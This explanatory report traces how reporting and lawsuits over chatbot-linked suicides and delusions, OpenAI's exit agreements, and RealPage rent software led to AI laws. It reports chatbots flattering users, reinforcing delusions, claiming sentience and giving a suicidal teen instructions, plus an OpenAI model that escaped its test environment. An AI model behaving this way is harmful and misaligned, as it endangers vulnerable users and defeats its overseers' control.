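Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. The public learned of his death that October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and the *Times* published an article by Kevin Roose about the case. The lawsuit and the article came within a day of each other. Character.AI announced safety measures for under-18s the same week, and nobody outside the company can tell which mattered more. Sewell's was the first such case to become widely known. Juliana had died three months earlier, but her family did not sue until September 2025.

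Garcia's lawsuit had effects that an article could not have had. In May 2025 a federal judge let it go ahead, declining to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage of the case. The Tech Oversight Project's campaign newsletter *AI Preemption Takes Center Stage, AI Chatbots Under Fire* overstated the ruling, announcing that the judge had rejected the claim that chatbots have free speech rights. Character.AI settled with both families in January 2026, and a settlement sets no precedent.

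Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him practical instructions. He died in April. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI on 26 August, the day Hill's long article about him appeared.

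The family had found the evidence and their lawyers had organised it. Hill's article brought it to a large audience, but other outlets covered the complaint within hours and would have done so without her. The lawsuit therefore deserves more credit than the article for what followed.

A complaint also includes only what one side selected from the logs. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Such messages would be compatible with his parents' account, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one message and undermine that advice in the next.

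In another case, the reporting came before any lawsuit. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. Using videos he had posted online of his conversations with ChatGPT, *The Wall Street Journal* reported later that month that the chatbot had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. Within about ten days of the report, the attorneys general of California and Delaware cited his case and Adam's in a letter to OpenAI expressing "serious concerns". LexisNexis' *CA Policymakers Zero in on Chatbots* (2025) summarises the letter. OpenAI had reason to listen, because it was trying to restructure as a more conventional business and both officials were reviewing the plan.

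Court filings have since become the main source of new cases. NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits over alleged harm from chatbots by September 2026, and Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families, announced three more against OpenAI the following month.

### What OpenAI knew before the articles

| 2025 | At OpenAI | Outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March | Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders receive a burst of strange emails from users | Adam Raine begins to discuss suicide with ChatGPT |
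| Late April | The company releases an overly agreeable update and decides two days later to withdraw it | Users mock the chatbot's flattery |
| May and June | The head of safety systems briefs staff on protecting vulnerable users | *Rolling Stone* and the *Times* publish long articles on delusions |
| August | GPT-5, a less flattering model, becomes the default | Raine's parents sue |
| September | Parental controls begin | Two attorneys general write to the company |
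| October | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of distress | California passes a chatbot law |
| November | | The *Times* publishes its count of nearly 50 crises |

OpenAI's staff had worried about emotional dependence for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research there, tested how an early model answered questions about suicide and eating disorders. She found that it sometimes gave detailed, disturbing guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

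The people who emailed OpenAI in March 2025 said that ChatGPT understood them as no human had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI received the same kind of evidence as the *Times*, probably somewhat earlier, and could have compared it with its own records of the conversations.

For the April update to ChatGPT, engineers produced many versions of GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, and tested the best few on some users. One version, called HH inside the company, did best because people preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH flattered users and pushed too hard to prolong conversations, but managers released it anyway on 25 April.

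After the complaints, OpenAI staff traced ChatGPT's sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and praise users regardless of the truth, to its training. They had given too much weight to exchanges that users had rated well, and users like flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. GG was one of the last couple of updates, which Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and gave it to hundreds of millions of people from late April until August.

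OpenAI seems not to have known how many people were in trouble. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. Both accounts can be true, since software can flag messages without anyone seeing the flags.

GPT-5 came out nearly three weeks before the Raine lawsuit, and the work on sycophancy began before the first long articles, so neither the lawsuit nor the articles can have had much influence on the model. Parental controls are more closely linked to the lawsuit, since OpenAI announced them a week after the Raines sued. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* suggested that companies were making such changes to avoid federal regulation. OpenAI also began to search conversations for signs of self-harm and to alert parents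 when a teenager seemed to be in danger.

Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems more reliably than the older GPT-4o, but still missed patterns that emerged over a long conversation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review.

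Commercial pressure soon worked against the safety changes. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Altman said that OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. The same month, the head of ChatGPT warned all staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite protests from people who had become emotionally attached to it.

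### The missing denominator

Fifty cases could be nearly all there were or a tiny fraction. Reporters could not tell how common the harm was because they did not know how many people had been affected or how many used ChatGPT. To judge whether ChatGPT caused the harm, they also needed to know how often the same thing happens to similar people who do not use it. OpenAI supplied some of the missing numbers on 27 October 2025, when it estimated how many people's conversations showed signs of distress in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

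| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

None of these is an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed. A person in a manic episode will write to a chatbot much as they talk to everyone else, and someone planning suicide may get useful support from one.

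A comparison group is needed to tell whether ChatGPT affects the suicide rate among its users. According to the World Health Organization, more than 700,000 people a year die by suicide, or about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's weekly users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides a year among them, or almost 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The fact that someone who died by suicide had used ChatGPT is therefore almost no evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. The case against OpenAI over Adam Raine rests on what the chatbot wrote to him. But if ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, and no collection of press cases could reveal such an increase.

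The estimates are also sensitive to small errors because the signs are so rare. If the method wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row would be false alarms. The method could also miss people who hide what they are going through. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

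Another problem is that the company took its sample after GPT-5 had replaced the more flattering model, and it gave no comparable figure for the spring. OpenAI had the conversations needed to check whether the share of users showing signs of psychosis rose when GG arrived in March and fell when GPT-5 replaced it. That pattern would be strong evidence that the chatbot's behaviour matters.

### Evidence from clinics and experiments

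In 2023, before reporters raised the possibility, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University suggested that chatbots might set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. His team later searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose notes described potentially harmful use of a chatbot, most often involving delusions. Unlike reader accounts, these cases come from a known number of patients. But those patients were already ill, and the search could find only cases that staff had written down.

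In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. They had both her hospital records and her chat logs, a combination reporters usually lack, but they could not isolate the chatbot's effect because she had also been going without sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant.

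Other researchers have used journalism as data. *Delusions by design?* (2025), by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues at King's College London, drew on cases from the media and online forums. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Some of the 19 had already appeared in widely read news stories. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

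We can learn a good deal from these studies about how such conversations develop, but they are much less useful as independent confirmation of the press reports, because some of the cases are the same. A legislator who cites three articles and an academic paper may be citing one man's case four times. Incident databases have the same weakness because they also rely on the news.

Experiments are better at establishing cause, but so far they concern milder effects. OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long trial with 981 people in late 2024. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but participants decided how much to use it, and lonely people may have used it more. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants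 were more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to resolve it. This is good evidence that flattery distorts judgement, but it does not show that flattery can cause a psychotic episode.

Researchers at RAND and other institutions reported in 2025 that 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for help when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and more than nine in ten of them said it had helped. Their own judgement is a poor guide, because sycophantic answers also feel helpful. But a law that drove all these young people away from chatbots could also do harm, which would be at least as hard to count as the harm from chatbots.

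### New York and California act

New York passed the first American law on companion chatbots in its May 2025 budget, before most of the reporting on delusions and three months before the Raine lawsuit. The law requires companies to have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thinking, and to remind users, adults as well as children, at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human.

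California's SB 243 also predates the Raine case, despite later accounts that link them. Senators Steve Padilla and Josh Becker introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, and she campaigned for it. The state Senate passed it 28 to 4, according to Tech Oversight Project's *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*, before anyone outside Adam's family and OpenAI had reason to know about his conversations. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reported that coverage of his death and of the Meta leak drew more attention to the bill. The coverage probably also made a veto harder.

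SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies to have a suicide protocol for all users, and to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from showing minors sexual images or urging them into sexual conduct. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that might foreseeably encourage self-harm.

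Technology groups had preferred SB 243 to the other bill. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* found that two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California in the first half of 2025. Those sums also covered many other bills, so they don't show how much the industry spent on SB 243.

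OpenAI then helped to write the next set of rules. In early 2026, it and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of the vetoed bill, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after other child safety groups objected to the text and the process. The legislature took up the subject instead, and California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to build on the ballot measure's framework. Legislators named it Adam's Law, after the son of the Raines, who were suing OpenAI.

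Adam's Law still requires risk assessments, independent audits and time limits that only a parent can change, and it gives families a right to sue over several kinds of violation, according to Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. Adam's parents called it "a serious and much needed step forward". Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support. Other companies' trade groups had opposed it unless legislators reduced its costs.

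At least one duty seems to have narrowed by the final version. The late June version required a company to alert a parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of any of several serious harms. In the final version, as Padilla's office summarised it, the trigger is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or knowledge that the child has already engaged in it. One argument for the change is that frequent alerts about lesser risks could stop teenagers from confiding in anything or anyone.

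Adam's Law also limits excessive praise and flattery, but only for children. The best-documented victims of sycophancy, such as Torres and Brooks, were adults. In a letter to AI companies, 42 state attorneys general had already described "sycophantic and delusional outputs" as manipulative design that undermines people's autonomy, without limiting the point to minors. But by the time the legislature voted, the issue was framed as child safety, and adults' delusions had largely dropped out of the discussion.

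### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill to bar companion chatbots for minors, protects a narrower group than the state laws but is harsher. It would make it a crime for a company's chatbot to solicit self-harm or sexual conduct from a minor, and would require chatbots to tell users of all ages that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 at the end of April 2026, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Bereaved parents watched the vote and Hawley read out families' testimonials, according to his office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

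The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the bill's language too broad. The bill would also require every user to prove their age, so adults would give up some privacy to protect children. Another Senate committee advanced four more child safety proposals in August. Law360 reported in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* that these conflicted with a House-passed package that several senators had called "toothless". Congress had enacted no chatbot safety law when NPR reviewed the field in September 2026.

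### Google's part in the state laws

States moved faster. Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm* reported that chatbots were the most common subject of state AI bills in 2026. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington had enacted rules by the spring, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Presenting the issue as child safety helped here too. The Trump administration generally opposed state regulation of AI, but asked Congress to preserve state laws that protect children from chatbots.

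By then few companies wanted to oppose such bills openly, and the dispute shifted to their wording. In September 2026 NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country. It also found that technology companies had contributed heavily to many of the state bills, and that some of those already in force would exempt most of the popular chatbots.

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* had described in March how the exemptions worked. Bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska closely resembled a new Oregon law but added similar limits. All except Georgia's excluded chatbots built into another service. A company with a stand-alone companion app would have to comply, but one that put the same software inside a search engine or messaging app might not, so Google and Meta could be exempt. Some bills let only the state attorney general enforce them, so families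 could not sue under them. The extra protections for minors applied only if a company knew, or was reasonably certain, that the user was a child. In Arizona they applied only to minors with an account.

The evidence of Google's role in those six bills is strong but circumstantial. Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. The company did not answer Transformer's questions. An official of the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google, said he had seen no model bill but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see". His group objected to the rule on minors in Hawaii's bill because it thought the rule could force companies to check users' ages, which he said was impossible without invading privacy. Some safety advocates thought such rules were too weak, because a company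 could evade them when it knew a user was probably a child but had not been told so.

In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google proposes federal rules that would require chatbots to carry a notice that they are not sentient and to direct users to help when they ask about self-harm. Companies can meet these requirements fairly cheaply, and several already do.

The mother of Juliana, the girl in Colorado, had asked her state's legislators for a law to make chatbots safer for children. In March the Colorado bill had the most momentum of the six, according to Transformer, although its hearing had just been postponed. The bill contained the exemption for chatbots inside other services, but an anonymous source thought legislators might still remove it.

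Families can also sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, as the Raines did. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggested that rulings in such cases could set standards for chatbots before Congress does. One case concerns Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in October 2025. His family alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot had drawn him into a relationship and encouraged him to commit mass violence. Google replied that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline and that AI models are not perfect. Most of the new protections would not have applied to Gavalas because he was an adult.

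## OpenAI's exit agreements and the reporting of catastrophic risk

Adam Raine's parents could show a reporter what ChatGPT had written to their son. Some AI researchers, including people at the leading companies, fear much larger harms, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that escapes human control. No such catastrophe has happened, so reporters have no victims to interview. They can ask experts how likely one is, but the experts disagree and readers can't check their answers. Reporters have mostly investigated the companies that might cause a catastrophe, because a company's conduct leaves documents and witnesses.

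In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to promise never to criticize the company. Her stories showed that some of the people best placed to know whether OpenAI's models were dangerous could not speak freely, though they gave no evidence that any of the models was dangerous.

### How the agreements worked

In May 2024, OpenAI lost two of its most senior safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike at first announced only "I resigned", and other former employees had been just as quiet. On 17 May, Piper (2024) explained their silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen the exit agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, which included a non-disparagement clause that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed.

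Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Equity is a stake in the company, and it vests, or becomes the employee's own, after a set period of work. At OpenAI it often made up most of an employee's pay. OpenAI was therefore requiring leavers to stay silent to keep something they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million in equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

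Vox published Piper's second story, along with key documents, on 22 May. In two cases she reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When departing employees asked for more time, OpenAI insisted on the deadline or warned them that not signing could affect their equity.

When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused to sign, OpenAI changed its threat and told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Tender offers are sales arranged by the company, and because OpenAI is privately owned, they are usually the only way people can sell their equity. He would still own the equity but might never be able to turn it into money. A company that did this could truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity away.

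### What the executives had signed

After the first story, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the clause and said he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

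The documents made these apologies harder to believe. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the papers that set up the holding company for employees' equity. Under them, departing employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity, and the company could reduce to zero the holdings of anyone it dismissed. Kwon had signed a letter stating the 60-day condition in plain language.

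Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers but not that he read them, since chief executives sign many long documents prepared by lawyers. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence that he knew about the condition, because it would have been hard to miss. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune (2025). But Markov had since joined Anthropic, a competitor, and made the declaration in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who owns another competitor.

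By the time of the second story, OpenAI had promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from the clause, unless the company had likewise agreed not to disparage them. It did not at first promise that everyone could take part in tender offers.

The evidence that the reporting caused this change is very strong. The equity clause was about five years old, and Kwon's team had known about it for a month, yet that spring OpenAI was still telling departing employees to sign within a week. It backed down five days after Piper's first story. Kokotajlo had already said publicly that he had given up his equity, so another reporter might have found the agreements eventually. This change is harder to reverse than most company responses, because OpenAI can't easily reimpose an obligation after releasing someone from it, though it could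 write stricter contracts for new staff.

### From an open letter to proposed laws

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body. They wrote that staff should be free to go to the public if no such process existed. They also argued that whistleblower law would seldom protect them because many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

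The signatories said little about specific dangers. Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that OpenAI's staff were "recklessly racing" to be first to build AI that can do anything a human can, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Readers could not test this insider's judgement of the company's conduct the way they could test Piper's documents.

Other insiders complained anonymously to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies may not obstruct people who want to report to the SEC, so these insiders could point to an existing rule that OpenAI might already have broken. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a statement from their lawyers, lists four alleged violations, including requirements that staff get the company's consent before giving confidential information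 to federal authorities and give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI non-disclosure agreement and fine the company. The SEC had replied by mid-July, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation.

Five senators then wrote to Altman on 22 July, asking whether OpenAI would enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements or block critics from selling equity (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). On 1 August, Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, wrote to ask him for the revised contracts. OpenAI replied that it had cancelled the non-disparagement terms in May, according to the Press Herald (2024).

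Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees who faced retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the need for such protection with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They point out that an employee who had warned the government of that danger beforehand might have had no legal protection.

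The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups backed the bill. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a committee. Also in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote.

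California acted sooner, when Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, in September 2025. Its whistleblower provisions protect safety warnings only if the danger could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify.

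Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, which might suspend parts of SB 53.

### Who cited the reporting

| Step | News stories cited |
|---|---|
| Open letter, June 2024 | None |
| Lawyers' letter to the SEC, July 2024 | Refers to "public disclosures" of the contracts |
| Five senators' letter, July 2024 | Piper's second story; another Vox article; *The New York Times*; *The Washington Post* |
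| Grassley's letter, August 2024 | Two *Washington Post* stories |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as announced in May 2025 | None, but Grassley's office gives his 2024 letter as background |
| SB 53, September 2025 | None |

The five senators relied on Piper most directly. They cited her second story in a footnote to their question about non-disparagement, then asked about tender offers, a detail she had revealed. The open letter names no article, but its first principle also opposes punishing critics through any "vested economic benefit". Some of the people who wrote it had left OpenAI and knew the terms before Vox reported them. Her stories probably made it safer for them to speak, since OpenAI had just released most former staff from their non-disparagement promises.

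Grassley's letter shows how a citation can make a reporter's contribution look larger than it was. He cited the *Post*'s story about the SEC complaint, but the *Post* had obtained the whistleblowers' letter from his own office. He had also objected to restrictive non-disclosure agreements, mostly in government, for more than a decade. The exit agreements gave him another example, and he might well have proposed an AI bill after the SEC complaint even if Piper had written nothing.

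### Later reporting on safety practice

Grassley's letter also cited a *Post* story from July 2024 about the testing of GPT-4o, in which employees said OpenAI had rushed safety checks to meet a launch date. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported a broader pattern. Some testers had less than a week with a new model, o3, after getting six months with GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster. This is plausible, but automated tests find only the dangers somebody has thought to test for. The following month the company opened a public web page for its safety results and promised regular updates. It did not present the page as a response to the story, and publishing results does not give testers more time.

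Also in April 2025, Fortune reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had told governments it would publish. Anyone could confirm that the report was missing. Google said the model was still experimental and that a full report would come with the final version. It published a short report about a week after the story. The story probably hastened publication, though Google had already planned to publish one.

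Dismissals are much harder to investigate. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised concerns about children. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is suspicious, but outsiders can't tell which account is right. The case gave Sayidali and colleagues a new argument for the federal bill, since almost nobody in her position can prove retaliation.

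Two watchdog groups gathered many of these accounts in "The OpenAI Files", drawing on legal documents, insiders and media coverage (Nolan, 2025). It is a useful guide to the accusations, but only partly independent of the press reports.

### Too little attention, or too much?

Scientists and companies had put catastrophic risk on the policy agenda before Piper's stories, with little help from investigative reporters. In May 2023 Altman and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November.

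One complaint is that the press still neglects catastrophic AI risk because it seems speculative. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial for urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article for calling the risk "purely hypothetical". Its title sums up the counterargument that the bigger a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention. For example, a 1% chance of 10 million deaths has the same expected death toll as 100,000 certain deaths.

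The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure the 1% probability. If the real chance is one in a million, the expected loss falls to ten deaths. Journalists therefore have good reason not to report such a figure as a finding, but much less reason to ignore the subject, because they can still investigate whether a company that says its product might be catastrophic is taking the precautions it promised.

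Other critics think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people are already suffering. The linguist Emily Bender responded to the 2023 statement by calling for attention to "real harms" instead of Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, according to Fortune (2023). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

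*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) went further and argued that none of the developments needed for an AI catastrophe had appeared, while lost jobs, bias and concentrated power were already evident. The first claim became harder to defend within a year, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment. That is at least an early form of the behaviour that worries safety researchers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, testing whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more in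 any case. This is good evidence that the headlines do not distract readers.

The survey experiments are weaker evidence about governments. A respondent can worry about two things at once, but a committee can't use the same hearing time for both extinction and welfare fraud scores. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people treat AI as human, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) comes closer to an answer. It finds the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate problems largely unsupported, because attention to those problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of existential risk. But attention to present harms might have grown faster without that competition.

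Recent lawmaking also gives little sign that one subject drives out the other. Newsom signed SB 53 and the chatbot law SB 243 about two weeks apart. In September 2026, a month after a Senate committee advanced four child safety proposals, Senate negotiators were debating whether AI companies should have to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*).

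The wording of SB 53 shows crowding out more clearly. If an OpenAI employee warned California officials that a flattering chatbot was endangering a few vulnerable users, the harm would fall below the law's threshold of 50 deaths or injuries. Grassley's standard of a substantial and specific danger could cover both that employee and one who feared a biological weapon.

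## Rent-setting software, data workers and military targeting: three contrasting outcomes

In October 2022 ProPublica reported on rent-setting software that may have cost millions of American tenants a few dozen dollars a month each. The harm was far smaller than an AI catastrophe, and no tenant in the story was as memorable as Robert Williams or Adam Raine, but the report was followed by a federal antitrust case, bans in several cities and states, and settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

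Two other investigations described much worse suffering but led to far less legal change. In January 2023, *TIME* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling abusive text for OpenAI. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza.

### How pooled data can raise rents

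RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each vacant apartment every day. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) lists the private information that two RealPage products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, took from landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Landlords had long phoned competitors to ask what they charged, but RealPage had data on the rents tenants had actually agreed to pay. The software's recommendations depended partly on competitors' data, though a landlord could not look up a particular competitor's figures.

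Suppose Ann and Ben each own 100 similar apartments on the same street. The table shows Ann's monthly rental income, with the number of apartments she rents out in parentheses.

| | Ben charges $2,000 | Ben charges $2,150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann charges $2,000 | $190,000 (95) | $200,000 (100) |
| Ann charges $2,150 | $182,750 (85) | $197,800 (92) |

If Ann alone raises her rent from $2,000 to $2,150, she loses ten tenants and her income falls. If both landlords raise their rents, tenants have no cheaper building nearby, so each landlord loses only three and earns more than before. But if Ben charges $2,150, Ann earns even more by staying at $2,000 and filling her building with his former tenants. Ben has the same incentive, so competition keeps both rents at $2,000.

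A program that recommends rents to both Ann and Ben can weaken this incentive, even if they never meet. Ann has less reason to fear that Ben will undercut her if his rent comes from the same program and hers already reflects his latest leases. The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage's "guardrails", rules that overrode the model, tended to push rents up, and that rival landlords discussed pricing at meetings the company held.

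The software could also raise rents without coordination, by detecting a rise in demand sooner than a cautious manager would. In 2017 RealPage's chief executive told investors about a large client that had tried to keep 97% or 98% of its apartments occupied. The client found it could increase revenue by 3% to 4% by charging more and filling only 95%. Ann and Ben's figures follow the same pattern, but a landlord could discover it without coordinating with anyone.

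### How strong was the evidence against RealPage?

Some of ProPublica's best material came from RealPage's own sales talk. The company's website promised landlords that they could outperform the market by 3% to 7%. At a conference in 2021, a colleague asked Andrew Bowen, a RealPage executive, what role the software had played in recent rent increases of up to 14.5%. "I think it's driving it, quite honestly," he replied. Companies exaggerate to customers, so these statements are weak evidence of how much the software raised rents, but they are hard for RealPage to disavow in court.

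The reporters also examined one Seattle neighbourhood, where ten firms managed 70% of 9,066 apartments. All ten used RealPage's pricing software in at least some of their buildings, so the software may have priced fewer than 70% of the apartments. At one complex whose owner had adopted YieldStar, rents had risen 42% since 2012, against 33% at similar downtown buildings. Rents had barely moved at an older building nearby that used no such software. Rents at two buildings can differ for many reasons, and ProPublica acknowledged that the software's effect was hard to separate from the effect of a housing shortage.

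How often landlords took the advice is also disputed. Former employees told ProPublica that landlords accepted as many as 90% of the recommendations. RealPage later put the figure at about 35%, according to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against ‘Rent-Setting’ Software* (2025).

The tenants in the story could not say how much the software had cost them. Amanda Tolep, a barista, faced a 33% rent increase, to $1,600 a month, and moved half an hour's drive away with her husband. She had been paying a reduced pandemic rent, so much of the increase might have happened without the software. Incident databases seldom record losses like hers, which are spread across many people and hard to attribute.

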